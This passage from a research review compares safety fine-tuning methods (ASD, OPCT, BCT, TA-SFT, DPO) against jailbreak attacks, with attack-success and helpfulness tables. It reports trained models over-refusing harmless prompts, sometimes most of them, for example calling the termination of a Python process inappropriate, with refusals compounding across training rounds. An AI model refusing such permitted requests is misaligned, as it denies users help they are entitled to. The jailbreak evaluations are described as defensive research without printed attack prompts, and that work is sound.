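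ASD also compares the two copies' probabilities for many possible next tokens, whereas OPCT's score uses only the token the student chose. ASD adds a second loss, called an anchor, which keeps the student's answers to ordinary prompts close to the teacher's.

The final test used 100 new requests and counted a request as broken if any of several attacks succeeded. Some attacks allowed about 1,000 attempts per request. For comparison, the researchers tested models trained with distributional adversarial training (DAT), an earlier method that fine-tunes on a wide range of attacks paired with refusals.

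| Model | Requests broken, of 100 | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 100 | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 44 | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASD | 14 | 31.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, untrained | 100 | 80.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, DAT | 47 | 42.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, ASD | 8 | 44.0% |

ASD protected both models better, but the version of Qwen that resisted most attacks failed to help properly with more than two thirds of the harmless prompts. In one case, it called ending a Python process inappropriate and then gave the commands for doing so. Its MMLU score dropped by less than one point.

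Akhondzadeh and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B on saved refusals of the plain requests, which is essentially BCT with automated attacks. After one round, this model answered 40.4% of the harmless prompts, compared with 75.6% for a model trained with ASD in a similar one-round test. But the two models reached different levels of safety, so the comparison doesn't show which method has the better trade-off. After three rounds of the BCT-like training, no attack on the training requests succeeded, but the model answered only 3.6% of the harmless prompts.

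The anchor had a larger effect than the choice of method. Without it, the one-round models answered 1.2% of the harmless prompts after the BCT-like training and none after ASD. Scoring the student's own answers evidently doesn't prevent over-refusal when all the training prompts are harmful.

The same study tested whether models switch to refusing after a forced compliant opening. This should be the main strength of on-policy training, but the advantage appeared clearly in only one of the two models. With Qwen, ASD produced more refusals than DAT after every length of opening. With Llama, both methods had a 9% compliance rate after eight forced tokens, and DAT produced more explicit refusals than ASD (16% compared with 6%).

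### The model must already behave well on the plain prompt

Consistency training teaches the model to repeat its response to the plain prompt when the request is reworded. If the model gives a counterfeiting tutorial when asked directly, BCT would train it to give one after the story too. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* therefore removed pairs in which the model complied with the plain harmful request. This filter keeps the training from teaching harmful answers, but the model gets no direct training on the requests where it most needs correction. A base model that complies with many plain harmful requests would have few pairs left. Gautam and colleagues cite earlier work showing that consistency training can reinforce a model's existing misbehaviour.

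A single refusal is weak evidence that the model behaves well. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of 100 plain harmful requests, the untrained Qwen model gave at least one harmful answer to 29 of the requests and the untrained Llama model to 37. A developer should therefore sample several answers to each plain prompt and check that they are the right kind of refusal before using that prompt to generate targets.

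If the model doesn't refuse reliably, the developer may be able to add guidance to the teacher's prompt. For Llama, Akhondzadeh and colleagues wrote in the teacher's prompt that the request was harmful and that the model must refuse. They left this instruction out of the student's prompt. This loosens the condition slightly, since the model must still behave as the developer wants under some prompt, but that prompt can include added guidance.

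Akhondzadeh and colleagues also show how much the student's safety can depend on the teacher's. Suppose both have produced the same opening $w$. Let $r_S$ and $r_T$ be the probabilities that the student and the teacher go on to refuse, and let $K$ be the KL divergence between their possible continuations. Then

$$|r_S - r_T| \le \sqrt{K/2}.$$

If $K$ is 0.02, the two probabilities differ by at most 0.1. If the teacher refuses 90% of the time, the student must refuse at least 80% of the time. If the teacher refuses only 5% of the time, the student's rate can be anywhere from 0% to 15%, so the bound isn't useful. In practice, the training loss only approximates $K$, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that even these bounds hold.

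However, *EOPSA* (2026), which trains small Qwen3 models with a similar on-policy method, reports that students became safer than their frozen teachers. Replacing the teacher with the current student every 100 steps raised the average defence success of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 83.5% to 91.6%.

Replacing the teacher can also pass mistakes from one round to the next. In ASD, the anchor keeps each student close to the latest teacher on ordinary prompts. If that teacher has already started refusing harmless requests, the anchor preserves those refusals, and the next round can add more. This may be one reason the final models over-refused so much. Using the original model for the anchor while updating the teacher for harmful prompts might prevent these refusals from building up, but Akhondzadeh and colleagues did not test this.

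## Choosing between small safety datasets and consistency training

A developer who has collected reworded harmful requests still has to decide which answers to train on. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* provides the closest evidence. It compares BCT, which trains on the model's own current answers, with DPO and with SFT on answers from an older model, and none of the three did best on every model.

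### Older answers and fresh ones

Google DeepMind researchers argue that a fixed set of safe answers can go stale in two ways. Specification staleness occurs when the developer's policy changes. For example, a company may start answering questions about drug doses while its saved refusals still train the model to decline them. Capability staleness occurs when an older, weaker model wrote the answers, so the new model learns the older model's weaknesses along with its refusals. BCT's fresh answers avoid capability staleness, but avoid specification staleness only if the current model already follows the new policy.

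To test for capability staleness, the researchers trained Gemma 3 models on answers from Gemma 2, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash. DPO used the model's response to the plain request as the preferred answer and its response to the reworded request as the rejected one. It therefore used the same fresh refusals as BCT and added the model's own unsafe answers as examples to avoid.

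The first number in each cell of the table is the attack success rate, averaged over the two jailbreak tests. The second is the percentage of harmless prompts answered, averaged over the two tests of harmless prompts. Before training, 47% to 70% of the attacks succeeded.

| Model | SFT on older answers | DPO | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | not run | 12 / 76 | 9 / 80 |
| Gemma 2 27B | not run | 8 / 81 | 10 / 81 |
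| Gemma 3 4B | 11 / 83 | 22 / 89 | 27 / 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12 / 77 | 10 / 81 | 15 / 91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13 / 85 | 6 / 74 | 6 / 76 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was more helpful after training on older answers than after BCT, answering 87.5% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts compared with 73.1%. With about 105 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is roughly 4 to 25 percentage points. But training on older answers also left the model easier to jailbreak, with an attack success rate of 11.2% on ClearHarm compared with 2.9% after BCT.

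Gemma 3 27B showed the opposite trade-off. Training on older answers made it slightly safer than BCT did, but it answered only 70% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 89% after BCT. The harmonic mean of safety and helpfulness on these tests was higher with older answers for Gemma 3 4B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and higher with BCT for Gemma 3 27B.

DPO allowed fewer attacks than BCT on three of the five models. All five answered fewer harmless prompts with DPO, although the difference was less than one point on two of them.

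Tests of general ability provide better evidence for capability staleness. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, both Gemma 3 models scored 1.6 points lower after jailbreak training on older answers than after BCT. Gemini scored 0.5 points lower, within the margin of error. In the sycophancy experiments, training on older answers written by GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered Gemini's MMLU score from 90.3% to 66.4%, while BCT left it at 89.1%. The researchers suggest that answers only one model generation old may be too recent to do much harm.

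GPT-3.5 Turbo also wrote the refusals in the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs dataset. Short refusals may do less damage than old answers to exam questions, but a team that trains a current model on that dataset should test the model's ordinary abilities.

In these jailbreak results, training on the older answers and BCT each lowered the average attack success rate by at least 43 points on every model that received both. The results do not show that fresh answers are always better. Practice at refusing reworded requests may therefore matter more than which model wrote the refusals.

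### Other evidence from reasoning models

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared sources of answers on five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They drew all the training prompts from one dataset, SafeChain, and fine-tuned in three ways:

- SFT on answers from a larger reasoning model.
- SFT on the model's own saved answers. An added instruction told it to refuse harmful prompts, and the classifier Llama Guard removed unsafe results.
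- On-policy training, in which a frozen copy of the model saw an added instruction and scored the student's current answers.

The third method resembles OPCT, but the teacher sees extra guidance instead of a plainer version of the request. The table shows the published results averaged over the five models. The reasoning score covers mathematics, science and coding.

| Training answers | Harmful answers (%) | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts refused (%) | Reasoning score |
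|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54 | 0.3 | 68 |
| Another model's | 41 | 2 | 64 |
| The model's own, saved | 17 | 18 | 65 |
| The model's own, current | 12 | 11 | 68 |

Training a model on its own saved answers made it much safer than training it on a larger model's answers, but all five models then refused more harmless prompts. The instruction to refuse may explain both effects, since the larger model's answers came from an existing dataset. Llama Guard also judged which answers were harmful in the final test, so the test favours the training data that Llama Guard had filtered.

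On-policy training had the best averages for safety and reasoning, but Fu and colleagues had searched for an especially effective instruction for it, so some of the gain may come from that instruction rather than from using current answers. Against PAIR, an attack that keeps rewriting a request until it works, SFT on saved answers did better than on-policy training on three of the five models.

### Why the published rates cannot settle the choice

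No published study seems to compare TA-SFT or similarity-based selection directly with BCT or OPCT. Lu and colleagues compared TA-SFT with other forms of SFT and with KTO. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) introduced OPCT and compared it only with SFT-style consistency training.

The Google DeepMind researchers tried negative preference optimisation, which, like TA-SFT, learns from unsafe answers alone. They could not get it to work well even after much tuning, so they left it out of their results. This failure is weak evidence about how TA-SFT would have performed, because TA-SFT uses a different penalty and mixes in thousands of ordinary examples.

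Without a direct test, ranking the methods by their published attack success rates (ASRs) can be meaningless. Those rates were 20% for TA-SFT with 1,000 unsafe answers, 3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash after BCT, and 1% for Qwen3-8B after OPCT. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, an ASR estimates how often a particular population of attacks succeeds, and that population depends on the harmful requests, the attacker's resources and the definition of success.

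Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison of two studies sound: the studies must estimate comparable quantities, and each must measure its own quantity accurately. Medical researchers would not compare one treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate, however many patients took part.

The three rates above fail the first condition because the tests differed in their starting models, attackers, numbers of attempts and thresholds for success. BCT's own ASR is 3% in one of these studies and 17% on one model in another.

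Even with the same model and attacks, the attack success rate (ASR) depends on how researchers combine the attempts. Fu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, trained on its own saved answers, against human-written jailbreaks. Only 1.4% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded for 90.6% of the 159 harmful requests.

Two models with the same single-attempt ASR can also carry very different risks when attackers can retry. Suppose model A always fails on 10% of requests and never on the rest, while model B has a 10% chance of failing on any request. Both have an ASR of 10% with one attempt per request. With ten independent attempts per request, the ASR remains 10% for model A but rises to 65% for model B ($1 - 0.9^{10}$).

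### The methods side by side

The table compares the methods on practical points. "Screening" means using similarity to find and remove risky examples from task data. The entries describe experiments so far, many on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

| | Small set of safe answers | TA-SFT | Screening | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Base or aligned | Base | Usually aligned | Aligned | Aligned |
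| What to collect | Harmful prompts and safe answers | Harmful prompts and the model's unsafe answers | Task data and, for most filters, labelled reference examples | Plain requests and reworded versions | Plain requests and reworded versions |
| Source of the target | A person or another model | None; the loss penalises unsafe answers | None for safety; the task data supplies its own answers | The model's saved answer to the plain request | A frozen copy that scores current answers |
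| What it generalises to | New plain requests, and reworded ones less reliably | New plain requests, and some rewritten ones with more data | Existing refusals, which it partly preserves | New requests with familiar and some unfamiliar jailbreaks | New role-plays and scenarios from an adaptive attacker |
| Over-refusal | Rises with the dose and depends on the wording | Similar to safe answers at equal safety | Little evidence | 3 to 18 points fewer harmless prompts answered on Gemma and Gemini | Reportedly less than BCT on one model |
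| Ability lost | Usually little | Little with 1,000 unsafe answers; unknown with 100 | Less than one point in LARF's tests | Usually little after one pass; one collapse after nine | Up to 22 points on a mathematics test |
| Compute | One short SFT run | SFT plus a search for the penalty weight | One scoring pass before fine-tuning | One round of sampling, then SFT | New answers at every step |

The row on generalisation reflects the training prompts as well as the methods. Most small safety datasets contain plain requests, whereas BCT and OPCT train on reworded ones. A developer can pair reworded prompts with safe answers from any source, as in the experiment with older Gemini and Gemma answers.

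### A base model and no safe answers

Consistency training is a poor first step for this team because a base model that complies with many plain harmful requests produces few good answers to train on. If the team may use another model's output, it should start with a few hundred safe answers from that model. These cost very little, and the team can choose their wording and add helpful answers to harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

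If the team can't use another model's answers, TA-SFT is a reasonable alternative. The team should collect at least 300 unsafe answers, because a model trained on only 100 did little better under attack than one trained on safe answers. It also needs a classifier to identify the unsafe answers and someone to read a sample of the trained model's replies.

The model may also be able to write its own safe answers when an added instruction tells it to refuse. Fu and colleagues measure how well an instruction works by its "teacher flip rate", the share of harmful prompts that draw an unsafe answer without the instruction and a safe one with it. They tried three instructions on each of three models, with flip rates from 9% to 78%. In every model, instructions with higher flip rates led to fewer harmful answers after training. The chance of this order appearing at random is one in six for each model,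 or about 1 in 216 for all three if the tests are independent.

The team would first have to fine-tune its base model on ordinary instructions and then measure the flip rate. This rate can't exceed the share of prompts that the model answers harmfully without help. If that share is 60% and the best instruction has a flip rate of 10%, the model can't yet write its own training data reliably.

### An aligned model and customer data

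This team wants to keep the model's existing refusals. It should test the model on plain harmful requests before and after a trial run on the customer's data. If harmful answers increase, the team can screen the data for risky examples and then mix in 100 to 250 refusals. If the damage appears only after the main training run, the team can try one-example recovery.

The team can sample these refusals from the aligned model before fine-tuning it on the customer's data, so that they match the model's current policy and style, which a public dataset may not. Training on another model's answers may make the model less safe. In Fu and colleagues' results, Qwen3-8B's average rate of harmful answers rose from 27% to 34% after it was trained on the larger model's answers.

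BCT would help only if the customer also needs protection against reworded requests. The original aligned model should then supply the target answers, because the fine-tuned version may already comply with plain harmful requests. This follows from how BCT works, but it needs testing on customer data.

### A model that fails only on reworded requests

BCT is a sensible first choice for this team because the model can already produce good refusals. The team should train for one pass through the data, include helpful answers to harmless prompts, and test the model on ordinary tasks afterwards.

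If the team has refusals from its previous model, it should train a second version on those refusals and compare the two. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT would prevent about 7 more harmful answers per 100 attacks than training on the older refusals, but it would also turn away about 10 more of every 100 harmless prompts that look harmful. For a product that receives ten such harmless prompts for every attack, BCT is better only if one harmful answer is at least 14 times as bad as one needless refusal. A team can easily accept that ratio for answers about weapons, but less easily for insults.

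If an adaptive attacker still succeeds after BCT, OPCT may be worth its extra compute, but the team should then retest the model on ordinary tasks. DPO needs no data beyond what BCT already collects, so it is easy to add to the comparison when harmful answers would do especially serious damage. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, DPO was no safer than BCT and slightly less helpful.

### Using the methods in sequence

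A small safety dataset could first teach a base model to refuse plain requests, and consistency training could then extend those refusals to reworded requests. This is an inference from separate experiments, but Kim and Kim's results make it plausible. Their small safety dataset left Llama-3.1-8B safe on nearly all plain requests but unsafe on about a fifth of jailbreak-style prompts, and BCT needs failures of this kind as data.

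The second stage would also copy faults from the first. If the model opens every refusal with the same apology, BCT saves that apology as a target. After TA-SFT, the team should keep only clear refusals or useful safe alternatives as targets, and correct over-refusal before starting the second stage. Otherwise, if the training data includes harmless prompts, the model will learn to repeat its needless refusals in new settings.

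A written policy might replace part of the first dataset if the model can already follow instructions. *PolicyAlign* (2026) trains a model to behave the same way without a policy in its prompt as it does with one. It reports better safety on three assistants with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and less over-refusal than other training methods. This approach could also reduce specification staleness, because the developer can change the policy and generate new training targets.

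Han and colleagues found something similar with safety warnings. They put a fact in the teacher's prompt (for example, that children under two should not eat whole cherry tomatoes) and trained the student to give the warning without seeing the fact. On safety topics absent from training, OPCT did better than SFT in two models and matched it in the third. One model became less willing to help with some harmless requests.

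### An experiment that would settle the comparison

Existing studies often change both the training prompts and the source of the answers at the same time. A better experiment would start with one model that refuses plainly worded harmful requests but answers reworded ones, and train a separate copy in each of the following ways.

| Version | Harmful training prompts | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
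| SFT on plain requests | Plain | Refusals from another model |
| SFT on reworded requests | Reworded | The same refusals |
| Similarity-based selection | Reworded, chosen by similarity from a larger pool | Refusals from another model |
| TA-SFT | Reworded | A penalty on the model's own unsafe answers |
| BCT | Reworded | The model's own refusals of the plain versions |
| OPCT | Reworded | Scores on the model's current answers |

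Comparing the first two versions would show how much the reworded prompts contribute. Comparing the second and fifth would show whether fresh answers help when the prompts are the same. Researchers could include a true base model by first training it on ordinary instruction data and a small safety dataset, which would also test the two-stage approach.

Every version should use the same number of harmful requests and the same ordinary examples, including harmless prompts that sound harmful. OPCT needs more compute for the same data because it generates many answers to each prompt. The researchers should run a second comparison with equal processor time, in which the methods that need less compute can use more requests or more training passes. That total should include the time spent choosing settings, and each method should get the same number of trials on a separate validation set.

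For the final test, the researchers should train an adaptive attacker against each version and then test every attacker on every version, in case one attacker learned badly. They should keep at least one type of attack out of all the training data, and a judge that took no part in the attacks should check the ones that appear to succeed.

The test also needs more requests than most studies have used. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an ASR of 5% from one of 10% at the 5% significance level, researchers need about 435 independent requests per method. Han and colleagues tested 83. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show whether a difference is repeatable.

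The results should include over-refusal and ordinary ability at several checkpoints so that readers can compare the methods at the same level of safety. If SFT on reworded requests matched BCT on all these measures, developers could reuse old refusals and focus on collecting more varied rewordings. If BCT kept more ordinary ability at the same level of safety, that would be good evidence for using fresh answers.
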